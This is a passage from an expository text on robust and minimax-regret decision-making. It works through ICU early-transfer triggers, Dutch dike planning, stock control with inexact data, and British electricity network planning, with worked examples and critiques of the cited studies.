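The transition probabilities T(i, j) form a table with ten rows, one for each score, and 13 columns, one for each place the patient can go next without an early transfer. Grand-Clément and colleagues estimated all 130 probabilities from data on past patients and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are narrow. At score 1 the intervals run from 0.0004 below the estimate to 0.0008 above it, and the widest, at score 8, run from 0.0047 below to 0.0094 above.

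A robust Markov decision process replaces the single table of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set U of possible tables. The planner solves max over π of min over T in U of R(π, T), where π is a policy and R is its expected total reward. This is the worst-case rule stated in terms of rewards instead of losses. For each policy, the planner averages over patients' possible outcomes within each table, then finds the table with the lowest average reward.

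The simplest uncertainty set lets every row vary independently within its intervals. The worst table then has the lowest allowed chance of recovery and the highest allowed chance of death at all ten scores. If the errors in the rows were independent, they would be very unlikely to all be this unfavourable together. If they had a common cause, such as the patients' age or genetics, they would follow some pattern, and this set contains many tables that no such pattern could produce. The planner sacrifices some performance to guard against these tables too.

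In the preprint's preferred sets, each row is a weighted average of shared *factors*, each a list of 13 probabilities describing one typical way in which patients' health develops. The weights are fixed, and only the factors are uncertain. Suppose there were two factors, one for stable patients and one for declining patients, and the stable factor had 90 per cent of the weight in the row for score 3 but 30 per cent in the row for score 8. If declining patients did worse than estimated, both rows would get worse, but the row for score 8 would change seven times as much. The worst case therefore could not make score 3 much more dangerous while leaving score 8 unchanged. Grand-Clément (2021), in *Robust and Interpretable Sequential Decision-Making for Healthcare*, describes this kind of set as significantly less pessimistic than earlier ones, and a computer can still find the robust policy efficiently.

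The hospital model uses eight factors for ten scores, so it does not force the rows to be very similar. With seven factors, 10 of the 130 fitted probabilities fell outside their confidence intervals, and with five, 70 did.

The researchers tried two widths for the factors. The first applies the narrowest interval of any score to every factor. The second comes from a simulation that drew 10,000 tables from the confidence intervals and fitted factors to each. The preprint divides the width of this second set by the square root of the number of simulated tables, so simulating more tables would shrink the set without any new patient data. Neither set matches the confidence intervals exactly. With the trigger at 5, the worst table has 5 probabilities outside their intervals under the narrow set and 20 under the simulated one.

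All three sets mainly describe sampling error, which Manski would call statistical imprecision because more patient records would shrink the intervals. Grand-Clément and colleagues also mention unobserved differences between patients, which could bias the estimates in a sample of any size, but they do not widen the sets to allow for them. U also leaves out deeper uncertainties, such as how much an early transfer helps.

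### Why the worst-case trigger is never higher

The main theorem is that, under the conditions above, the worst-case trigger is never higher than the nominal one. (The preprint states it as strictly lower, but its proof allows the two to be equal.) The proof relies on an earlier result about factor sets, which is that one table in U is the worst for a given policy from every starting score, and that the robust policy is also the best policy against its own worst table. The argument then goes as follows:

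1. Suppose the nominal policy transfers patients at some score. Under the estimated table, a transfer is then worth more than waiting, even if the hospital makes the best choices afterwards.
2. Under the same table, waiting and then following the robust policy can't be worth more than waiting and then making the best choices. It is therefore also worth less than a transfer.
3. Under the robust policy's worst table, waiting and then following that policy is worth no more than it was under the estimated table. A transfer is worth exactly the same as before.
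4. A transfer therefore beats waiting under the worst table too. Since the robust policy is the best response to that table, it must also transfer patients at this score.

None of these steps requires the policies to be triggers. Even if the condition on staying fails, the robust policy transfers patients at every score where the nominal policy does.

The same argument works for any other table in U. The robust trigger is therefore the lowest trigger obtained from any table in the set, and adding tables can lower it but never raise it. A hospital with ten competing models of its patients, all within one such set, would in effect adopt the model that leads to the earliest transfer.

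This resembles the alarm example, in which escalating had a loss of 4 in either state and the worst-case planner escalated whether or not the alarm sounded. The ICU planner still uses the score because U is small and, in every table it contains, waiting is more dangerous at high scores than at low ones. If U included a table in which patients at score 2 were as likely to crash as those at score 9, the planner might transfer both.

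### When robustness delays action

The third step of the proof requires an early transfer to have the same value in every table. The planner is unsure what will happen on the ward but treats the result of a transfer as known, so taking the worst case can only make waiting look worse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting is worth 10 minus the score and escalating is worth 5. The two are equal at a score of 5, which is the trigger if the hospital escalates on ties. Now suppose that waiting could be worth up to 1 less than estimated. A worst-case planner values it at 9 minus the score, so the trigger falls to 4. If escalating could also be worth up to 2 less, the planner values it at 3, and the trigger rises to 6.

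| What may be worse than estimated | Worst-case trigger | Minimax-regret trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting, by up to 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Waiting, by up to 1, and escalating, by up to 2 | 6 | 6 |

In general, the worst-case trigger is 5, minus the possible shortfall from waiting, plus the possible shortfall from escalating. Only the difference between the shortfalls matters, so being more cautious about both options can make escalation earlier, later or leave its timing unchanged. Minimax regret moves the trigger by less in the second row because it also counts the loss from escalating when waiting would have gone as well as estimated. On a continuous score, its trigger would be 4.5, halfway between the other two.

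Economists have reached the same conclusion about when to stop waiting. Nishimura and Ozaki (2007), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, studied a firm that is considering an investment it cannot undo and cannot settle on one set of probabilities for the profits. Investing exposes the firm to the uncertain profits, so a firm that evaluates them by the worst case tends to wait longer. The effect is reversed for a worker choosing between a job at a known wage and further search, because accepting the job ends the uncertainty. Miao and Wang (2011), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, showed that this kind of uncertainty can hasten or delay a decision, depending on whether it affects the payoff from continuing more than the payoff from stopping.

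In the ICU model, early transfer has a known payoff, like the job at a known wage. For a real patient, it is closer to the firm's investment, because nobody knows exactly how much the transfer will help or who else will need the bed.

### What the experiments found

The full dataset has 296,381 hospitalisations. Grand-Clément and colleagues kept only medical patients who came through the emergency department, and removed incomplete records and transfers between hospitals, which left 174,632. In the single-patient model, the nominal trigger was 6, and the worst-case trigger was 5 under all three uncertainty sets.

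Lowering the trigger from 6 to 5 raises the share of patients eligible for early transfer from 10.2 to 27.1 per cent, because score 5 alone contains 16.9 per cent of patients, more than scores 6 to 10 combined. The researchers advise hospitals to be "slightly more aggressive" when they are unsure of the parameters, which seems to understate a change that makes nearly three times as many patients eligible. They also acknowledge that both triggers depend heavily on the chosen rewards, and say that the single-patient model is mainly a way to find bad tables on which to test a whole hospital.

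They ran those tests on a simulated hospital with unlimited ward beds and a fixed number of ICU beds. Patients arrive on the ward or directly in the ICU, and the hospital can transfer a ward patient early only if an ICU bed is free. If a patient crashes when the ICU is full, the ICU patient closest to finishing treatment goes back to the ward to make room. With the estimated probabilities, 1.93 per cent of simulated ward patients died there, compared with 2.2 per cent in the records.

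The researchers ran every trigger with the estimated table, with 20 tables drawn at random from the confidence intervals, and with the worst tables from each uncertainty set. The changes below are relative to the results with the estimated table.

| Table used in the simulation | Change in mortality | Change in length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most | 0.3% to 1.0% on average, depending on the trigger |
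| Worst case, narrow factor set | 18% to 23% higher | up to 2.5% longer |
| Worst case, simulated factor set or independent rows | 40% to 50% higher | up to 5% longer |

Hospital planners often check a policy by varying its parameters at random, and the table shows how much that check can miss. When 130 numbers vary at random, many errors cancel out, and 20 draws are very unlikely to include a combination in which most of them are harmful. Errors of less than one percentage point in individual probabilities can together raise mortality by a fifth if they are all harmful.

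The worst-case figures are useful as a warning about how far mortality could rise, but the experiment doesn't show how probable a rise of this size is. Grand-Clément and colleagues misread the confidence intervals when they argue that some of the bad parameter values are as likely as the estimates because they lie within the intervals. The data usually support values near the estimate much better than values near the edge of the interval, and the worst tables combine many values near the edge, with a few beyond it.

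With the estimated table, and with the worst tables from the factor sets, lowering the trigger generally reduced mortality but raised ICU occupancy, so a hospital choosing a trigger still has to decide how many beds it will use to prevent a death. With independent rows, however, going from no early transfers to transferring the sickest patients (everyone at score 8 or above) reduced both mortality and occupancy in the simulation. The researchers suggest that early transfer may benefit these patients without filling the ICU, but they distrust the result because the tables behind it are so extreme.

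### A limit on ICU occupancy reverses the result

The preprint also considers a hospital that wants to keep average ICU occupancy below 72 per cent and chooses the trigger with the lowest mortality within that limit. Using the estimated table, the hospital would choose a trigger of 5. Under the worst table from the narrow factor set, however, that trigger leads to 74.0 per cent occupancy. To stay within the limit in the worst case too, the hospital has to choose 6, which leads to 71.9 per cent.

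| What the hospital wants | Trigger with the estimated table | Worst-case trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The highest reward for a single patient | 6 (10.2% eligible) | 5 (27.1% eligible) |
| The lowest mortality with ICU occupancy below 72% | 5 (27.1% eligible) | 6 (10.2% eligible) |

Both rows use the same hospitals, patients and narrow uncertainty set, but robustness lowers the trigger in the single-patient model and raises it in the model with an occupancy limit. A bad table makes waiting on the ward more dangerous, which favours earlier transfer. It also means that more patients need ICU beds, so a hospital with an occupancy limit can stay within it only by making fewer early transfers.

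In the second row, 71.9 per cent is only just under the limit. The researchers also chose the worst table by its lowest single-patient reward, not by the highest occupancy. Another table in the same set might fill more beds, and then even a trigger of 6 might break the limit. The calculation shows that the direction can reverse, but it doesn't establish that 6 is a safe trigger.

An appendix to the preprint helps explain the reversal. It describes a ward with many patients, each following the single-patient model, and a maximum number of early transfers per period. Solving this exactly is impractical because the number of combinations of scores grows exponentially with the number of patients. The researchers instead replace the maximum with a penalty on every transfer. They can then consider each patient separately, subtracting the penalty from the value of an early transfer. If the hospital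 can make more transfers per period, the penalty falls, and so does the trigger.

The fixed value of 3,797 for an early transfer therefore rests on an assumption about how scarce beds are. If patients deteriorate faster than expected, more of them crash and take up beds, so the charge should be higher in the tables that a worst-case planner worries about. Grand-Clément and colleagues recognise that the reward for a transfer should depend on the policy and the congestion it causes, but the theorem holds it constant. With the higher charge, the problem would resemble the last row of the invented example, where escalating may also be worth less than estimated. The trigger could then go up or down, depending on how quickly beds become scarce compared with how quickly waiting becomes dangerous.

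Some early transfers are possible even when the ICU is congested. In the simulation, the hospital could transfer patients at the five highest scores without much effect on how often it had to discharge someone from the ICU early. Patients discharged early had usually completed 75 to 85 per cent of their planned ICU stay.

In another version of the simulation, nobody leaves the ICU early and patients who need a bed wait in a queue, where they have a 6.84 per cent chance of dying in each six-hour period. More patients joined the queue as the trigger fell, but the increase was substantial only once transfers became quite aggressive. The average queue still became shorter, because patients transferred early spent less time in the ICU. Both versions support transferring roughly the sickest tenth of patients, but the case for also transferring patients with a score of 5 is much weaker.

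A hospital could also let the trigger depend on the number of free ICU beds, transferring more patients when more are free. In an earlier simulation with data from the same hospitals, such triggers performed about as well as fixed ones. The preprint does not establish whether a robust version would do better.

### How much a transfer helps, and what the score leaves out

The value of an early transfer is also medically uncertain. The single-patient model assumes that 0.09 per cent of patients transferred early die, whatever their score. In the same dataset, 9.5 per cent of patients who entered the ICU died, compared with 2.5 per cent of those who did not. These groups are not directly comparable, since many ICU patients were already very ill when they arrived. Still, assuming a death rate far below that of patients who never entered the ICU favours early transfer. The hospital simulation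 instead uses a separate rate for each score, which reaches 6.84 per cent at score 10.

If the death rate after an early transfer were 9.5 per cent, the transfer's value would fall from about 3,797 to 3,458. That is below the lowest value in the preprint's sensitivity analysis, about 3,597. The preprint proves that making a transfer less valuable can only raise the trigger or leave it unchanged. So the robust model allows for small errors in probabilities that the researchers could estimate from many patients, but it assumes a value for the treatment effect, which is much harder to measure. Doctors choose whom to transfer partly on information that isn't in the records, which biases estimates of that effect, and more records of the same kind would not remove the bias.

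The model also treats the current score as a complete description of the patient and ignores earlier scores. It gives the same prospects to a patient whose score has just dropped from 8 to 4 and to one who has been at 4 for two days, although a doctor might worry more about the first. Errors in the score do not necessarily spoil the results. If some patients at score 3 are sicker than they appear, the estimated probabilities for score 3 already include their crashes and deaths. But those estimates could become misleading if the hospital started to treat different patients or changed how staff respond to alerts.

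Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge that any such policy depends on the quality of the score. They considered models in which the hospital sees only an imperfect sign of the patient's true condition, but rejected them because these models are much harder to solve and their robust versions can produce policies that transfer patients at random.

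## Raising dikes in the Netherlands: robust plans that react to imperfect measurements

*Adjustable robust optimisation* is a method for planning a series of decisions in which later ones can respond to what has happened so far. Dick den Hertog and other researchers showed that it can handle imperfect readings with little extra computing. He also helped apply the method to Dutch dikes, but in that study he and his colleagues assumed the readings were exact.

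Two-thirds of the Netherlands is prone to flooding, and the country spends about €1 billion a year on its defences, according to *Adjustable robust strategies for flood protection* (Postek, den Hertog and colleagues, 2016). After the flood of 1953, a government committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. He balanced the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent, but the choice of a safety standard is ultimately political (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014, *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*). New legal standards came into force in 2017, and regional planners have to meet them as cheaply as they can without knowing how fast the sea will rise.

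### Decisions now and decisions later

In the simplest version there are two stages. The planner chooses x now, then observes the uncertain quantity u, then chooses z. The worst-case problem is

min over x of max over u in U of min over z of C(x, z, u),

where U is the uncertainty set and C is the cost. In ordinary robust optimisation the planner has to fix z together with x. Here z can wait, which is the same as choosing x and a rule δ at the start, with z = δ(u).

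A computer can rarely search through all possible rules, so planners usually consider only *linear decision rules*, of the form δ(u) = a + b·u. The computer then only has to find the number a and one slope b for each quantity observed. In some problems the best rule is linear, so this restriction loses nothing. But a linear rule can't level off or jump, and a trigger is a jump, because the agency does nothing up to a certain reading and builds a whole barrier beyond it.

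Decisions about dikes are also all-or-nothing, so Postek and colleagues did not use linear rules. They divided the uncertainty set into parts and computed a separate plan for each. Any two plans must be identical until the planner can tell which of their parts applies.

### A plan for 150 dike segments

The study covers the Rhine estuary around Rotterdam and Dordrecht, divided into 150 dike segments. Every ten years from 2020 to 2200, planners can raise any segment by 10 centimetres to 3 metres, but no segment more than once in 30 years. They can also choose from 14 larger measures that lower the water at many segments at once, such as replacing the Maeslant storm surge barrier or storing floodwater in a lake.

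Each segment must stay above a required height. This height starts at an initial value and increases by the total rise in sea level multiplied by the segment's sensitivity to the sea. In each interval of 20, 30 or 40 years, the sea may rise by up to 40 per cent more or less than forecast. The researchers took this range from the Dutch meteorological institute. At the end of an interval, the planners review the plan and follow one branch if the sea has risen by more than forecast, or the other if it has risen by less. Two reviews give four possible paths, and four reviews give 16.

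Each review works like a trigger, with the recent rise as the signpost and the forecast as the trigger value. The researchers chose that value for simplicity, so the study shows how much a reasonable trigger helps but not which value is best. When they based the branches on the total rise since 2020 instead, the plans hardly changed.

### Why reviews don't lower the highest cost

Postek and colleagues prove that no number of reviews can reduce the highest cost. On the path where the sea always rises faster than forecast, the plan must protect against the largest rise in the uncertainty set. Works that do so also protect against any smaller rise, so the planners could have committed to the same works in 2020. The most expensive path therefore costs at least as much as the best plan fixed at the start. The worst-case planner with the alarm was in the same position, because the alarm saved money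 only in the safe state.

The researchers therefore used two criteria. The safety standards must hold in the worst case, but the computer minimises the average cost of the paths, with equal weight on each. This assumes that at every review a rise above the forecast is as likely as one below it, so a probability returns to a method that was supposed to do without them. The results for reviews every 20 years, in millions of euros, were:

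| Plan | Average cost | Cheapest path | Most expensive path | Dike works in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (forecast only) | 1,005 | – | – | 588 |
| Robust, fixed in 2020 | 1,201 | 1,201 | 1,201 | 607 |
| Robust, one review | 1,157 | 1,107 | 1,206 | 607 |
| Robust, two reviews | 1,133 | 1,062 | 1,208 | 604 |
| Robust, four reviews | 1,122 | 1,037 | 1,208 | 607 |

Four reviews lower the average cost by 6.6 per cent, and more than half of the saving comes from the first. With reviews every 40 years, the saving is only 4.5 per cent, because the first review comes in 2060 and the study discounts future costs at 5.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a euro spent in 2060 counts as about 12 cents.

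Reviews barely change what the planners do in 2020. The flexible plans raise about 11 segments to a different height than the fixed plan does, typically 15 centimetres higher or lower, and spend almost the same in total. The effect is larger at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, where having two reviews changes the 2020 height of 22 segments and cuts the cost of that year's works from 940 to 903 million. These figures are rough because the solver ran out of time when a further saving of up to 3.5 per cent was still possible.

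### The price of relying on the forecast

If the sea rises 40 per cent faster than forecast, 123 of the 150 segments in the nominal plan eventually fall below the safety standard, many of them between 2040 and 2080.

In practice planners would notice and respond, so Postek and colleagues simulated that too. Every ten years the planners saw that the sea had risen 40 per cent more than expected, corrected their plan, and went back to assuming the forecast would hold. By 2110 they could not meet the standards, because some segments needed raising immediately but could not be raised again within 30 years of the last time. This limit works like a long lead time, since a planner who raises a dike by too little has to wait three decades to correct it.

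When the researchers dropped the 30-year limit after 2020, the repairs were possible and the total cost was 1,227 million, which exceeds the robust plan's cost on its most expensive path by less than 2 per cent. The financial case for the robust plan is therefore fairly weak. The stronger argument is that the repaired plan leaves some dikes below the standard until the next round of works, and the model does not include the cost of floods that could follow.

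The protection is also fairly cheap if it turns out to be unnecessary. If the sea never rises faster than forecast before the last of the four reviews, in 2100, the flexible plan costs 1,037 million, about 3 per cent more than the nominal one.

Postek and colleagues say that allowing for 40 per cent uncertainty adds about 8.3 per cent to the cost, and the journal version, by Postek, den Hertog and colleagues (2019), puts the increase at less than 10 per cent. The costs in the table imply increases of 20 per cent for the fixed plan and 12 per cent for the plan with four reviews. The increase is below 10 per cent only if the total includes about €2.6 billion for dikes where groundwater is washing away the sand underneath. Every plan must include those repairs in 2020, so their cost is of little use in measuring the price of robustness.

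### Minimax regret and today's dike

A planner who minimises regret can benefit from reviews even in the worst case. Van der Pol, Gabbert and colleagues (2017), in *A Minimax Regret Analysis of Flood Risk Management Strategies Under Climate Change*, compared two versions of the criterion in a conceptual model of dike height and building on the floodplain. In the conventional version the planner commits to an investment once, while in the adaptive version the planner can change it after learning more about the climate. They found that the prospect of learning changes the best investment today, and that the adaptive solutions are more robust.

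An invented example shows how this can happen. A high dike costs 16 now. A low dike costs 10, and raising it later costs another 8. If the sea rises fast and the dike is still low, a flood causes damage of 40.

| Plan | Slow rise | Fast rise, discovered in time | Fast rise, discovered too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dike now | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Low dike, never raised | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Low dike, raised if the rise is fast | 10 | 18 | 50 |

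A planner who has to commit today chooses the high dike, which has a highest regret of 6, compared with 34 for a low dike that is never raised. If the planner can count on discovering a fast rise in time, the low dike with a later increase is better under minimax regret, with a highest regret of 2. The high dike is still better under the worst-case rule, because its highest cost is 16 rather than 18. The choice of rule therefore changes which dike is built today, whereas the reviews in the Rotterdam study mostly affected later decisions.

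The advantage disappears if the discovery might come too late. The last column then counts, which raises the flexible plan's highest regret to 34, and minimax regret again selects the high dike. It therefore matters that van der Pol and colleagues consider several *learning scenarios*, which are assumptions about what the planner finds out over time. *Optimal dike investments under uncertainty and learning about increasing water levels* uses an earlier kind of model, which gives the rate of increase a probability distribution and assumes that a single event reveals the true rate. A planner who relied on that assumption could overestimate the value of waiting, and it is far from certain that real tide gauges would reveal a fast rise in time.

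### When the gauge may be wrong

Suppose a town has to build a wall at least as high as the water, which will reach somewhere between 0 and 2 metres. Without a reading, the town has to build the wall 2 metres high. If a gauge gives the exact level before construction, the town builds the wall to that height.

Now suppose the reading may be up to 0.3 metres too high or too low. If the gauge shows 1.2 metres, the water may be at 1.5, and a wall built to the reading would be 0.3 metres too low. The safe rule is to build to the reading plus 0.3, with a cap of 2 metres because the water can't go higher. In symbols, δ(y) = min(y + 0.3, 2), where y is the reading. The same reasoning works for other errors:

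| Largest error (m) | Wall if the gauge shows 0.5 m | Most the wall can exceed the water (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No gauge | 2 | 2 |

The largest possible excess is twice the error, since the gauge may read 0.3 metres too high and the town then adds another 0.3 in case it reads too low. If the error can reach 1 metre, the gauge no longer reduces the largest possible excess, because a reading of 1 metre is consistent with any level from 0 to 2, though low readings still allow a lower wall. Once the error can reach 2 metres, the town builds 2 metres whatever the gauge shows.

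The highest wall is 2 metres in every row, even with a perfect gauge, because the water may reach that level. A planner who looks only at the highest construction cost therefore sees no difference between using the gauge and ignoring it. One remedy is to find the rules that minimise the highest cost, then choose the one among them that costs least in an ordinary case.

A linear rule can't implement this remedy. The wall has to be 2 metres high for every reading from 1.7 upwards, but an upward-sloping line that reaches 2 at 1.7 goes above 2 for higher readings. The only line that is always high enough and never exceeds 2 metres is the flat one. A worst-case planner limited to linear rules would therefore build 2 metres every time, even though the gauge is never off by more than 0.3. Exact readings avoid the problem because the line "build to the reading" never goes above 2.

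### An experiment with unreliable stock figures

de Ruiter, Ben-Tal and colleagues (2014), in *Adjustable Robust Optimization with Decision Rules Based on Inexact Revealed Data*, give the general method. They treat the true value u and the reading y as two uncertain quantities, and require the constraints to hold for every pair whose difference is within the error bound. For linear rules, this adds only a few variables to the problem that the computer would solve with exact data. They also show that if the error bound is so wide that a single reading is consistent with every possible true value, the guaranteed result is no better than without any readings. This is what happened to the wall's largest excess at an error of 1 metre.

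They tested the method on stock control. Three factories supply one warehouse for 48 weeks, and a planner decides every two weeks how much each factory should make. Demand in each two-week period can be up to 20 per cent above or below its normal level for the season. The warehouse must always hold between 500 and 2,000 units. At the start, the planner sets linear rules that turn the demand figures available in each period into production orders.

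The table compares a planner who uses only exact figures with one who also uses inexact figures and allows for their errors. The errors are percentages of normal demand. (The working paper also describes them as fractions of the 20 per cent range, but its cost results don't fit that reading.)

| Demand figures available | Highest cost, exact figures only | Highest cost, all figures |
|---|---|---|
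| Exact up to the current period | 44,199 | 44,199 |
| Exact up to the previous period | 44,273 | 44,273 |
| Previous period within 5%, older ones exact | 44,582 | 44,438 |
| Nothing for the previous period, the one before within 5%, older ones exact | No safe plan | 44,955 |
| Nothing for the previous period, the one before within 10%, older ones exact | No safe plan | No safe plan |
| Previous eight periods all within 10%, older ones exact | No safe plan | 45,429 |

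When both planners can find a safe plan, using the inexact figures saves less than 1 per cent. The inexact figures matter much more when the exact ones are not enough to find a safe plan. In 12 of the 23 cases, the planner who used only exact figures could not guarantee the stock limits, and in nine of those 12, using the inexact figures made the guarantee possible.

The last two rows also show that a rough recent figure can be more useful than an exact late one. There is a safe plan when the figures for all of the previous eight periods have errors of 10 per cent, but not when the figure for the previous period is missing and the one before it has a 10 per cent error, even though all older figures are exact. An agency that delays its signpost until the data are clean could therefore be worse off than one that acts on provisional figures with a suitable margin.

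Better information lowers the highest cost for the warehouse, but not for the dikes. High demand could empty the warehouse and low demand could overfill it, so no single production schedule is right for both. For the dikes, all the constraints are hardest to meet in the same scenario, the fastest rise. A worst-case planner gains most from monitoring when overreacting and underreacting can both break a constraint, as in the hospital with a limit on ICU occupancy.

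De Ruiter and colleagues also simulated what happens when a planner treats inexact figures as exact. In one case, the planner knew past demand exactly and only the current figure could be off, by up to 5 per cent. The stock still fell below the minimum in 70 of 100 simulated demand histories and rose above the maximum in 44. In the worst case, it fell below the minimum in 80 of the 100. The rules reacted fully to every error because the planner had left no margin for it. When the only inexact figure was two periods old and within 1 per cent, the stock always stayed within both limits.

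More accurate demand figures did not always reduce the average cost. With no figure for current demand, the highest cost was 44,273 and the average was 34,905. With a figure accurate to 1 per cent, the highest cost fell by 66 but the average rose by 261. This happened because the planner minimised the highest cost first and considered ordinary demand only to choose among rules that tied, so even a tiny reduction in the highest cost justified a higher average. A planner who accepted a slightly higher maximum could have kept the lower average by ignoring the new figure.

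### A margin for the hazard and a margin for the signal

When a failure threshold lies above the current level, as with rising water, the trigger needs to be below it by two separate amounts:

trigger = failure threshold − largest rise during the lead time − largest error in the reading

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dike fails to meet its standard once the water reaches 2 metres, and that raising it takes 20 years. The forecast rise in that time is 0.4 metres, but it could be up to 40 per cent more (0.56 metres). If the gauge may be off by up to 0.3 metres, the trigger is a gauge reading of 2 − 0.56 − 0.3 = 1.14 metres. In the worst case, the water is at 1.44 metres when the gauge shows 1.14, and it reaches 2 metres just as the builders finish.

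If the gauge instead reads 0.3 metres too high and the water rises as forecast, the builders finish when the water is at 1.24 metres. That is 0.76 metres early, or 38 years at the forecast rate. The gauge's possible error accounts for 30 of those years and uncertainty about the rise for only eight. Halving the gauge's error would let the agency delay the spending by up to 15 years, so in this example it should probably improve its instruments before it refines its climate model.

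An agency that combines the two amounts into one safety margin can't make this comparison. It may also keep the old trigger after it installs a better gauge, even though the margin for the signal should then shrink. Faster construction reduces only the margin for the hazard.

If the agency underestimates the measurement error, the dike may not be ready in time. Suppose it assumes an error of 0.1 metres when the true error is 0.3 metres. It would then set the trigger at 1.34 metres, and the water could reach the failure threshold about seven years before the work is finished.

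If the agency overstates the error and assumes that the gauge may be off by 1.44 metres, the trigger falls to zero and it has to start building at once. Monitoring then looks useless, and an official might reasonably propose to stop paying for it, although the gauge may be good and only the bound is wrong. Overstating the error is also harder to detect than understating it. If two gauges at the same place differ by more than 0.6 metres, at least one is off by more than 0.3 metres, so a bound of 0.3 metres is too small. But no reading by itself can show that a bound is too large, so the agency has to compare old readings with more accurate later measurements and be willing to lower the bound when the errors turn out to be small.

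## Electricity network planning in Great Britain: minimax regret in yearly decisions to proceed or wait

British electricity planners have used minimax regret, which they call *least worst regret*, for about a decade to decide when to start building new transmission lines. The planners, first at National Grid and now at the National Energy System Operator (NESO), applied it in a study called the Network Options Assessment. National Grid's *Network Options Assessment Report Methodology* (2015) set a deadline of March 2016 for the first report.

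When the lines in one part of the country can't carry all the power available there, the operator pays some generators to produce less and others elsewhere to produce more. A new or upgraded line, known as a *reinforcement*, reduces these *constraint costs*. Customers keep paying these costs if the line is late, but if it's early, they pay to finance a line they don't need yet and may never need if the expected wind farms aren't built.

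### A yearly choice between starting and waiting

NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) describes a recent version of the method. Analysts estimate the earliest year each reinforcement could be in service. For each scenario of future supply and demand, they then find the delivery year with the lowest total cost over the line's 40-year life.

NESO recommends going ahead at full speed if the best year is the earliest possible one in every scenario, and the project can wait if the best year is later in every scenario. When the best year is the earliest one in some scenarios and later in others, NESO uses least worst regret to choose between the earliest date and a delay of up to three years. The trigger is the point at which no spare time remains, so in these mixed cases it has been reached in only some of the scenarios.

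NESO gives an example with two reinforcements, which could be ready in 2027 and 2028. Scenario A needs both on those dates. Scenario B needs the first in 2027 and the second in 2029. Scenario C needs the first in 2032 and never needs the second. The figures below are in millions of pounds:

| Decision in the first year | A | B | C | Highest regret if the figures are costs | Highest regret if they are benefits |
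|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the first, delay the second | 149 | 100 | 145 | 102 | 51 |
| Delay the first, start the second | 98 | 65 | 140 | 51 | 102 |
| Start both | 200 | 98 | 135 | 153 | 15 |
| Delay both | 47 | 68 | 150 | 15 | 153 |

NESO labels the figures as costs and concludes that it should delay both. But if they were costs, starting both would be the most expensive decision in scenario A, where both are needed on time. The figures fit the stated needs in all three scenarios only if they are benefits, and starting both then has the lowest maximum regret. The slip is in a teaching example, and there is no sign that NESO made it in a real assessment. The winning decision has a maximum regret of £15 million either way, so a reader who looked only at that number would not notice that the recommendation was backwards.

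The example also assumes that the operator learns quickly. In scenario C, the operator cancels the second reinforcement whatever it decided in the first year, so a wrong start wastes little money. If the operator took several years to recognise scenario C, starting too early could cost much more than in the example.

### False positives and scenario weights

According to NESO's *Methodology Review*, the energy regulator Ofgem was already worried in September 2016 about combining least worst regret with Gone Green, a scenario which assumed that Britain would meet its environmental targets. Ofgem thought this could produce false positives, meaning that companies would start work on lines nobody would need. NESO's 2025 method has a partial safeguard. If only one scenario justifies a reinforcement, analysts investigate what is driving the result and may recommend spending less at the start.

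The operator also worked with the University of Melbourne on a version that multiplies each scenario's regrets by a weight. After a trial, NESO adopted it from 2021/22 to help its committee discuss marginal projects. Analysts try many combinations of weights and see how often the recommendation changes.

In explaining these weights, NESO states that ordinary least worst regret assumes all scenarios are equally likely. This is a mistake, as an example from Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, makes clear. The best option in each scenario costs nothing, so the costs are also the regrets:

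| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Highest regret | Average with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2.3 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

Minimax regret selects x, which has the highest average cost of the three options. No other probabilities would give x the lowest expected cost. It has a lower expected cost than z only if scenario A has a probability of at least 75 per cent, and in that case y costs at most 1.25 on average, while x costs at least 3 in every scenario.

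### How an unused option changes the choice

Minimax regret measures each option against the best one available, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is cheaper than all the others in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if a single new option is added. This works when the new option is far cheaper than everything else in that scenario and very expensive in the rest. All the existing options then have a large regret in that scenario, so the one that was cheapest there has the lowest maximum regret. The new option isn't chosen because it does so badly in the other scenarios.

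In a smaller example, a planner can build any combination of projects X and Y. Minimax regret selects both, with a highest regret of 1. When a third project, Z, becomes available, it selects only Y, dropping X without adding Z. Project Z saves 2 in one scenario, so regret there rises by 2 for every plan without Z, from 0 to 2 for Y alone and from 1 to 3 for X and Y together.

A firm could exploit this to keep out a competitor's project by proposing one it never expects to build. Anderson and Zachary warn about this kind of gaming but don't report a case of it. They suggest that planners could measure regret against the median option instead of the best, because one artificially cheap proposal has little effect on a median.

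They also prove that many other regret-based rules have the same problem. Suppose a planner has at least three options and ranks them by a continuous function of their regrets that never falls when a regret rises. If changing one option's costs can never alter the ranking of two others, the planner must be minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities, even if nobody has stated them.

The proof begins by adding a third option. If it sets a new lowest cost in some scenario, the regrets of the other two options rise by the same amount there. Their ranking must not change, so it can depend only on the differences between their regrets. With two scenarios, each option is a point on a graph whose axes show its regret in each scenario. If the planner ranks two points equally, the point halfway between them must rank equally too, because if the first half-step were an improvement, the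 second would be as well. The planner's lines of indifference are therefore straight, and they are parallel because shifting two points together doesn't alter their ranking. The slope of these lines gives the rate at which the planner trades regret in one scenario for regret in the other, just as the odds do in an expected-cost calculation.

The worst-case rule avoids the problem because an option's highest cost doesn't depend on which other options are available. The rule ranks options by their costs rather than their regrets, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

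### Two good projects that the rule won't combine

Anderson and Zachary's example has two projects, X and Y, and two scenarios, A and B. Building X costs 3 in scenario A. In scenario B, building X costs nothing and leaving it out costs 4. Project Y has the same costs, and the total cost is the sum of the two projects' costs.

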